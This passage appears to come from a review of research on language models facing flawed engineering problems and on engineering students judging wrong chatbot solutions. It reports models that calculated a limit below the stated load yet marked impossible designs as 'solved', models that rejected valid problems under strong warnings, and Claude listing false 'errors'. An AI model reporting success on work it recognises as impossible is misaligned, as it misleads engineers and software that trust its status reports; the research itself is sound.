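A model might accept an impossible load because it cannot calculate the limit accurately enough. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested this explanation later in October with 12 models and 4,860 calls. They set the load on the collapsing beam and the speed of the bursting disk at known percentages above or below the limit, and asked for the limit in separate questions.

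For the disk, the limit comes from a balance of forces. Imagine cutting the disk in half through its centre. On each side of the hole, the metal must hold against the pull of the spinning disk and its blades, and at the moment of bursting

Y(b − a) = ρω²(b³ − a³)/3 + σb.

Here Y is the metal's yield stress, a and b are the disk's inner and outer radii, ρ is its density, ω is its rotation speed and σ is the pull of the blades on the rim. One flawed problem has a steel disk with radii of 99 and 170 mm and a yield stress of 1,000 MPa, so the left side of the equation is 1,000 × 71 = 71,000 newtons per millimetre of thickness. At the stated speed of 21,090 revolutions per minute, the metal contributes about 50,300 to the right side and the blades about 22,100. The total of 72,400 exceeds the left side, and the disk would have burst at 20,881 revolutions per minute, before reaching the stated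 speed.

This speed is only 1% above the limit, and rounding in the data could explain the excess. Beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse are better evidence, and Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each failed to reject beams in that range. Of 20 flawed beams with various loads, Opus 5 rejected one, Opus 4.8 none and Gemini 3.8 Flash two, although each model solved at least 19 of 20 valid beams. Their typical error on the separate limit questions was at most 0.014%, far too small to explain missing a 10% overload. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 flawed beams and disks they received and no valid ones.

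The new problems also corrected a weakness in the first study, where the stated load or speed was nearly enough on its own to identify the flawed twin. But the beam text still omitted the rule that the weaker cross-section governs where two different ones meet at a support. A model that used the stronger one would find most of the flawed beams solvable. When Yang and Wang stated the rule and declared the data exact, Opus 5 rejected five of 20 flawed beams, compared with none under the original text. In 13 of its replies to the 15 it accepted, it still said that the load was impossible, so the missing rule explains only some of the misses.

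A later test used 80 new designs to compare two kinds of prompt. One requested a full answer, and the other asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 flawed designs in one full-answer format but rejected all 40 when asked only that question. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted six of 20 flawed beams in full answers but rejected all 20 when asked directly. Neither model rejected a valid design with either kind of prompt.

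Other researchers have found the same gap outside mechanics. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, gave older models 1,000 faulty science questions. GPT-4 pointed out the fault in 35% of them when asked only to answer, and in 88% when asked whether the question had a problem. One question began with the false statement that quenching steel is the same as tempering it, and GPT-4 ignored this and answered the rest, which was about energy in metalworking. But the test contained no valid questions, so a model that found fault with everything would have scored 100%.

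Even after training, a model can detect that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions with missing information. Afterwards, it detected the missing information in 78% of test cases but declined to answer in only 64%.

It is still unclear why models accept problems they can recognise as impossible. Three of the four quantities in the beam problem do not depend on the impossible load, but models report a single status for all four. Yang and Wang suspected that models reported "solved" to avoid withholding the three valid answers. If so, Opus 5 should have rejected fewer flawed beam problems when more valid quantities were requested alongside the impossible one. Instead, it rejected 14 of 20 with no valid quantities and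 18 of 20 with three.

Another test used the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. Under this rule, Opus 5 rejected all 18 flawed disk problems, up from nine, and Opus 4.8 also rejected all 18, up from five. Neither model rejected a valid disk problem. But Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beam problems under the same rule. The prompt also drew attention to the option of declining, so the gains may not come from the penalty itself.

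### Replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed"

"Cannot solve" is an awkward choice for a model that has found a flaw and can solve a corrected version of the problem. It could also mean that the calculation was too difficult. In the new round of the first study, Yang and Wang instead had four Claude models choose between "solved" and "flawed". A model that chose "flawed" also had to name the type of defect and explain it. The prompt didn't tell the models to check for flaws.

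| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Valid twins solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, three models rejected many more flawed twins, but three, including Sonnet 5.5, solved fewer valid ones. Wrongly rejecting valid twins explains only part of that drop. Opus 4.8 rejected two valid twins and solved five fewer, while Sonnet 5.5 rejected none and solved four fewer. Each format was run only once, so some of the drop could be due to chance. Sonnet 5.5 already rejected nearly every flawed twin, so it had no overall gain from the new format.

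The change may have prompted models to look for flaws as well as report them. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, yet it rejected every flawed twin once "flawed" was an option. The list of defect types could also have served as a hint, so the word "flawed" may not explain the whole effect.

The researchers also tried a stronger warning on nine of the pairs, combining the new status with an instruction to check the problem first. GPT-5.5, which had already rejected all nine flawed twins, then rejected two valid ones, and the number of pairs it got entirely right fell from seven to four. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, found a similar trade-off in mathematics. Models that were told they could call a problem unsolvable caught more unsolvable problems, but some also refused more solvable ones.

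Other changes to the format did not help consistently. In the follow-up study, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 14 out of 20 when each of the four beam quantities had its own status, but a clearer rule for when to decline accounted for 7 of the 11 extra rejections. On new problems, separate statuses had no consistent advantage over the clearer rule.

### When software reads only the status

For an engineer who reads the whole reply, Fable 5.1's answer to the gauge problem may be more useful than a refusal. It gives the correct solution for the stated loads and bed and warns that the gauge reading does not match that solution, so the engineer can check the gauge.

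But the repair relies on a guess about which information is wrong. On a real site, the gauge might be right and the assumed load or soil stiffness wrong. Setting the reading aside would then remove the best evidence of the real fault. GPT-6-Astra's reply leaves that decision to the engineer and still includes the predicted uplift. The ideal reply would probably include both a status that shows the conflict and a separate solution for each possible correction.

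Software that reads only the status would treat all 12 misses by the three recent models as solved problems. Of the 11 repairs, six included an explanation in the record's "reason" field, which a program could have checked. The other five mentioned the flaw only in the text.

In the follow-up study, Opus 5 did not reject noticeably more flawed problems when it could run Python. In 22 of the 28 flawed problems it accepted, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. The software therefore has to compare the two values itself or ask the model a separate question about them. Yang and Wang suggest asking whether the design is feasible before accepting a full answer. This question would have caught every flawed design that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in the final experiment, but GPT-6-Luna missed six of 20 flawed disks even when asked directly.

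A separate check also has to cover the right kind of fault. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a system for designing structures that records which checks a design has passed, so that a model's explanation cannot replace a missing check. When the researchers planted faults, the system's rules caught the ones they were written to catch, but few of those that changed what the user had asked for.

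## Whether engineering students notice wrong chatbot solutions

Fable 5.1's reply to the gauge problem included a warning, but most chatbot errors come without one, and many of the people who have to notice them are students still learning the subject. In 2026, Deutsch and Oca of Duke University collected wrong answers from GPT-5.1, then asked engineering students to judge two of them alongside two correct ones.

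### GPT-5.1 on screenshots of concept questions

The researchers used 20 of the 30 questions in the Force Concept Inventory and 26 of the 32 in the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism, both multiple-choice concept inventories. They sent GPT-5.1 a screenshot of each question 100 separate times and let it reply only with a single letter, A to E. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to 1.0 so that its answers could vary.

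| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Correct trials | 1,525 of 2,000 (76.25%) | 1,485 of 2,600 (57.12%) |
| Questions right in all 100 trials | 11 | 11 |
| Questions never right | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.1 answered 20 mechanics questions 100 times each and was right about three quarters of the time overall, but on most questions it was either almost always right or always wrong. It got 11 questions right every time, three right 98 times out of 100, and three wrong every time. Results were mixed only on the other three, where it averaged about 44%. On two of the questions it never got right, it chose the same wrong letter all 100 times.

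The 2,000 mechanics trials repeated 20 questions 100 times each, so the margin of error on the 76.25% figure is about 17 percentage points. It would be about 2 points if every trial had used a different question.

Deutsch and Oca call every wrong answer a hallucination, but a one-letter answer cannot contain an invented equation or show whether the model misread the picture, misapplied a concept or guessed. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes one such error whose cause was visible in the models' working. A diagram showed a horizontal force on an object on a slope, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems. On a 30° slope, a horizontal push of 100 N has a component of 87 N along the slope and a component of 50 N pressing the object into it. A model that misread the arrow would use 100 N and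 zero in otherwise correct equations, and a one-letter answer would not show where the error came from.

The images probably lowered GPT-5.1's scores, as they seem to have done for GPT-4o on the same mechanics inventory, but the researchers did not test a text version for comparison. They also don't report whether the model could reason before answering, which helped some models in EngTrace. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (2025) found similarly uneven results for other models. The best ones beat the average university student on four inventories with images but struggled with many individual questions.

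### Why asking again cannot expose a stable error

A student without an answer key might ask a chatbot the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. This can reveal when the model has no consistent answer. If it is equally likely to give either of two answers, five replies will all agree only about 6% of the time.

Asking a chatbot the same question several times and taking the majority answer fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. On one electricity question, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in 87% of trials and never chose the right one. With five replies, that option would win a majority vote about 98% of the time, making the error more common than if the student had asked once. All five replies would agree on it about half the time (0.87⁵ = 0.50). On the two mechanics questions with 100 identical wrong answers, more repetitions would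 only have made a student more confident in the wrong answer.

The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested withholds an answer when two attempts disagree, so it also misses errors that both attempts repeat. Rewording the question might change some repeated answers, but Deutsch and Oca sent identical screenshots every time, so they did not test this. If rewording does not expose the error, the student needs a check that does not depend on the model, such as a separate derivation or a textbook.

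### How 38 students judged four solutions

For the second part of the study, Deutsch and Oca recruited engineering students through flyers and mailing lists. In an online survey, 38 of them looked at four questions, each with GPT-5.1's chosen option and a brief explanation. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Deutsch and Oca instructed them not to use AI. Two of the four solutions were wrong, and both came from questions on which GPT-5.1 had picked the same wrong option in most trials.

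| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

The students were better at spotting wrong solutions than at recognising correct ones. They accepted wrong solutions in six of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected correct solutions in 16 of another 76 (21.1%).

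Deutsch and Oca write in their results section that participants were less accurate at rejecting hallucinated solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the figures they give show the opposite. They describe the result correctly in their discussion. Their conclusion that students do not reliably detect hallucinated solutions is also hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 92%.

Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from one electricity question. Students could take part if they had studied either mechanics or electricity and magnetism, so some may have been judging a subject they had never taken. The survey also asked directly whether each solution was correct, which probably made students more suspicious than they would be while doing homework.

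Rejecting correct answers matters more when a chatbot is usually right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them correct, and students accept and reject them at the same rates as at Duke. They would accept about four of the 50 wrong answers and reject about 200 of the 950 correct ones. Four out of five rejected answers would be correct, and students who noticed this might stop checking.

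Deutsch and Oca also found that more frequent AI users tended to judge fewer solutions correctly. The Spearman correlation, which compares the students' rank order on two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was ρ = −0.364 (p = .025). With only 38 students, the plausible range is wide, from about −0.6 to just below zero. The scores also varied little, because the students made only 22 mistakes in total, so at least 16 students judged all four solutions correctly.

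The correlation does not show that frequent users were more likely to accept wrong solutions. It uses each student's total of correct judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have scored lower because they distrusted correct ones.

Students who find a subject hard may also use AI more often. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, 2026) found a pattern consistent with this at Boston University. Early in the semester, 10 of 24 students in the top quarter by midterm marks had never used AI for mechanics, compared with 3 of 22 in the bottom quarter. Even without these complications, four questions and 38 volunteers from one university would be too few to estimate how well engineering students in general detect errors.

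Students may be much worse at noticing mistakes when nobody asks them to look. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) reports a trial in the German Physics Olympiad in which GPT-4o gave participants feedback on their solutions. Some of the feedback was wrong, and the participants hardly ever noticed, although they were strong physics students. They were receiving help rather than being tested on whether they could spot errors.

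### When students stop checking

In *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering*, Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026) studied how students decide that an answer is good enough. In autumn 2025, students in seven classes at two universities solved homework-style problems by hand. About a week later, they solved the same problems using only an AI tool of their choice, and had to keep prompting it until they believed the answer was correct. At least 194 students took part in each phase.

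On three of the four topics, students generally did better with AI. For example, they calculated the moment of inertia of a cross-section correctly 20–29% of the time by hand and more than half the time with AI. The exception was shear and moment diagrams, which show how internal forces vary along a beam. Students did better by hand on half of the eight parts of that topic. Some of the improvement with AI may have come from seeing the problems a second time, since no group solved them twice by hand.

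Students submitted answers they believed to be right, so the wrong submissions indirectly measure the errors they missed. With AI, 95% of answers for the supports of a simple cantilever were correct, but only 63–78% were correct for a simply supported beam with several types of load. For that beam, the remaining 22–37% were wrong answers that students had accepted. The share of all wrong answers that students accepted is unknown, because nobody counted the ones they rejected. The work was also optional extra credit, so some students may not have tried very hard.

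The students' confidence barely reflected these differences. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.2–3.3 for support forces and concrete design, and 2.8–2.9 for the other two topics.

When asked why they had stopped prompting, 40% of second-year students gave reasons that the researchers classed as trust or faith in the answer. Fewer than a third had checked it by hand. Among fourth-year students, 27% relied on trust and 46% on handwritten checks. Experience may explain the difference, but the fourth-year class had only 22 students and was solving a different problem. Swenty and colleagues conclude that most students did not check the output or use judgement. That conclusion is stronger than these figures support, since fewer than half of the students in either group gave trust as their reason.

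### What students call a hallucination

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to give examples of hallucinations, describe how they identify them and say why they happen. They sorted the replies into themes, which help explain which errors students are likely to notice.

Of the 87 comments about types of hallucination, the largest group, nearly a quarter, concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Students also used "hallucination" for incomplete answers, attachments the chatbot ignored, and replies that repeated the same failed solution. One student described a model that jumped between pin numbers and contradicted itself, much like ChatGPT's answers about the electronic switches.

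These comments do not show which errors are most common. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that a missing reference is easy to discover, but someone who does not know the subject can miss flawed reasoning. For example, a student who had never learned the difference between fixed and simply supported beams would have no reason to report PL/8 as a hallucination.

Of 96 comments about detection, 54% described judging the answer by how it seemed, for example illogical, too general or unexpectedly long. The other 46% described checking the answer. Most of these checks involved lecture slides, books, other websites or running the code, but 30% involved going back to the same model, for example to ask the question again, request a source or ask how confident it was. One student reasonably took a changing answer as a sign of guessing, but an unchanging answer is not necessarily correct, since GPT-5.1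 gave the same wrong letter 100 times.

Some students thought that a model searches a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. A student who believes this might trust answers on familiar topics too readily, assuming the database covers them. The students were reporting their own habits, and the researchers did not test whether any of the methods worked.

### Three errors in a power-factor design

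In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe how they made error-finding part of the assessment in a power-systems course at Georgia Tech. They gave students ChatGPT's solutions and asked them to identify, explain and correct the mistakes.

The spring 2025 problem concerned an alternating-current source that supplies two kinds of power. Real power P, measured in watts, does useful work. Reactive power Q, measured in volt-amperes reactive (VAr), flows back and forth between the source and the load. It does no useful work but adds to the current in the wires. The power factor measures how much of the supply is useful:

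power factor = P/√(P² + Q²).

The load in the problem always uses 50 W of real power, but its reactive power varies from −36 VAr (supplied) to 60 VAr (consumed). The designer can add a permanently connected inductor, which consumes reactive power, and a switched capacitor, which supplies it. The task is to choose their sizes and a switching rule so that the lowest power factor over the range is as high as possible. Since real power is fixed, this means keeping the largest leftover reactive power as small as possible.

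OpenAI's o1 wrote that a common approach is to cancel the reactive power at the two extremes of the load. Its inductor consumes 36 VAr, which brings the total to zero when the load is −36 VAr and the switch is open. Its capacitor supplies 96 VAr when the switch is closed, which brings the total to zero when the load is 60 VAr (60 + 36 − 96 = 0). In its solution, the switch closes when the load rises above 12 VAr.

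The best design cancels the reactive power at −12 and 36 VAr, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range. It needs an inductor that consumes 12 VAr and a capacitor that supplies 48 VAr, with the same switching point.

| Load's reactive power (VAr) | Left over in o1's design | Left over in the best design |
|---|---|---|
| −36 | 0 | 24 |
| −12 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 |
| 36 | 24 | 0 |
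| 60 | 0 | 24 |

The table omits signs because only the size of the leftover affects the power factor. The lowest power factor is 50/√(50² + 48²) = 0.72 in o1's design and 50/√(50² + 24²) = 0.90 in the best design. The source voltage is 100 V, so the best inductor has a reactance of 100²/12 = 833 ohms and the best capacitor 100²/48 = 208 ohms.

The instructors counted three errors. First, o1 cancelled at the extremes. Second, it stated that up to 60 or 96 VAr could be left over, although its own switching rule kept the figure to 48. Third, it claimed that one could not do better with a single fixed capacitor and inductor. The instructors objected that the capacitor was switched, not fixed, but the claim is also false because a better pair exists.

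The first error comes close to an invented design rule, because o1 presented it as common practice and no valid derivation leads to it for this problem. A student could test the claim that no other design does better by moving both cancellation points inwards by 1 VAr. This lowers the largest leftover from 48 to 47, so the original design cannot be the best. Checking the units or repeating the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

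The marking rubric recorded how many errors each student identified and how much of the solution they corrected. Of 30 students, 11 found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. So 19 students (63%) missed at least one error, though Talkington and Molzahn's text gives 66.33%. Eight students corrected everything, and seven more got both reactances and the power factors right but not the load ranges for each switch position.

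One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, reached the same wrong result and did not know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is a good check only if the student does not make the same mistake as the chatbot.

The instructors' solution may also contain a slip. It describes the power factor as leading when the source supplies reactive power, a case engineers normally call lagging. This doesn't affect the reactances or the value of 0.90, but a student who used the normal labels could lose marks if a grader followed the solution literally.

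In autumn 2023, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of the eleven errors in GPT-4's answer to a similar problem. Some of the errors were obvious. GPT-4 gave one reactance as 4,167 ohms when its own formula gives about 4.2, and it subtracted the reactances of two capacitors in parallel, which do not combine that way. Still, 18 of the 28 students could not produce a fully correct solution. The classes and problems differed, so the lower detection rate in 2025 cannot be attributed to subtler errors alone.

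The students also knew that they were looking for errors, and every solution had some. The published results don't record how often they objected to correct steps, so the assignment gives no false rejection rate, unlike the Duke survey. The instructors didn't test the students before and after the assignment either. By the end of the spring 2025 semester, OpenAI's o3 could solve both power-factor problems essentially correctly, so the exercise would need new problems or deliberate errors.

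### Whether error-finding exercises improve detection

None of the engineering exercises described here measured whether students got better at finding errors. *Using a Generative AI Assignment to Promote Verification and Conceptual Understanding* (DeSimone, 2026) came closest to a before-and-after comparison. Students in a statics course at George Washington University had ChatGPT 5.1 produce shear and moment diagrams for four beams, then corrected its reasoning until the diagrams were right. Most of the model's errors were wrong signs in the support forces or moment diagrams, or misread images.

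The students' average confidence in identifying and communicating errors in such diagrams rose from 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5. But they were also preparing for an exam on the same material, which may have contributed to the rise, and their confidence may not show how well they can find errors. In the Duke survey, students who were more confident that they could detect AI errors tended to score slightly lower (ρ = −0.301, p = .066), though this could easily be due to chance.

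*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes an exam that gave 24 students at Penn State Brandywine a mixture of ordinary problems and solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate. For the evaluations, students could earn up to four points each for identifying the errors, justifying their criticism and showing a correct approach. On a 25-point scale, they averaged 21.2 on the evaluations and 19.1 on the ordinary problems.

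On seven of the eight topics, students scored higher when evaluating a solution than when solving the problem. The exception was stress concentration, where they averaged 18 for evaluating and 21.3 for solving. The solution on that topic was the one Rape judged to have fundamental flaws. A higher mark for evaluating does not necessarily mean better detection, since a mostly correct solution gives a weak student somewhere to start.

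Rape got the errors by telling Claude to make some and list them, but the list can be wrong. In one problem, two identical rods hold up a rigid beam that turns about a pin. Claude listed its moment equation as an error and gave a "correct" version that was the same equation with every sign reversed. It also wrote that the two rods must stretch equally because the beam is rigid. That would be true if the beam moved straight down, but this beam rotates, so a point further from the pin moves further.

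In Claude's solution, the rods are at distances a and 4a from the pin, so the outer rod stretches four times as much as the inner one and carries four times the force. The load P acts at 2a. If F is the force in the inner rod, balancing moments about the pin gives

F × a + 4F × 4a = P × 2a,

so F = 2P/17, or about 0.12P, and the outer rod carries about 0.47P. Claude's proposed correction would give 0.4P in each rod. It is a misapplied rule in what was meant to be the list of errors. The list also omits a real error, which is that the solution's vertical force balance leaves out the force at the pin. An instructor who marked from this list could penalise a student for being right.

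Instead of an assignment, the Boston University study used nine demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each, given in one section of a mechanics course in spring 2026. In the first, Gemini drafted a lab report with an incorrect free-body diagram and a graph of made-up data. In another, the instructor gave Gemini standing instructions to act as a tutor that asks students for a plan, a free-body diagram and a check of whether the result makes physical sense. Two later demonstrations covered testing models against known solutions, including a test on which leading models did better on textbook problems than on original ones.

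Geng and colleagues asked students in all sections how they checked AI answers, with about 100 responding each time.

| Reported way of checking | Start of semester | End of semester |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem again independently | 25 | 30 |
| Following the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Comparing with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Comparing with online sources | 8 | 14 |
| Little checking, or only in some cases | 5 | 12 |

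Solving a problem again is a better check than following the steps, so the first two changes are encouraging, but more students reported doing little checking. Language models sorted these written replies, and no person had yet validated the sorting. The table combines students who saw the demonstrations with those who did not, so it cannot show what effect the demonstrations had. Of the 60 students who attended at least one demonstration and answered the survey, 25 said the demonstrations had changed how they used AI at least somewhat, and 21 reported no change.

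Large majorities of the students agreed, both times they were asked, that they could tell whether an AI solution to a mechanics problem was correct, but the researchers did not give them any solutions to judge. Even a difference in test scores between sections would have been hard to interpret, because students had chosen their sections and one of the researchers taught the section with demonstrations.

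Outside engineering, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared how pupils with and without training judged AI answers. In a French school, 76 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and 40 did not. Two days later, all used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

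Pupils who had attended the workshop were less likely to accept an incomplete prompt (52% against 67%). When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the other pupils. They also distinguished more sharply between replies to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether the chatbot was correct. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The weak replies mostly came from missing information in the prompt, so a pupil who learns to notice a vague answer may still accept a precise but false formula.
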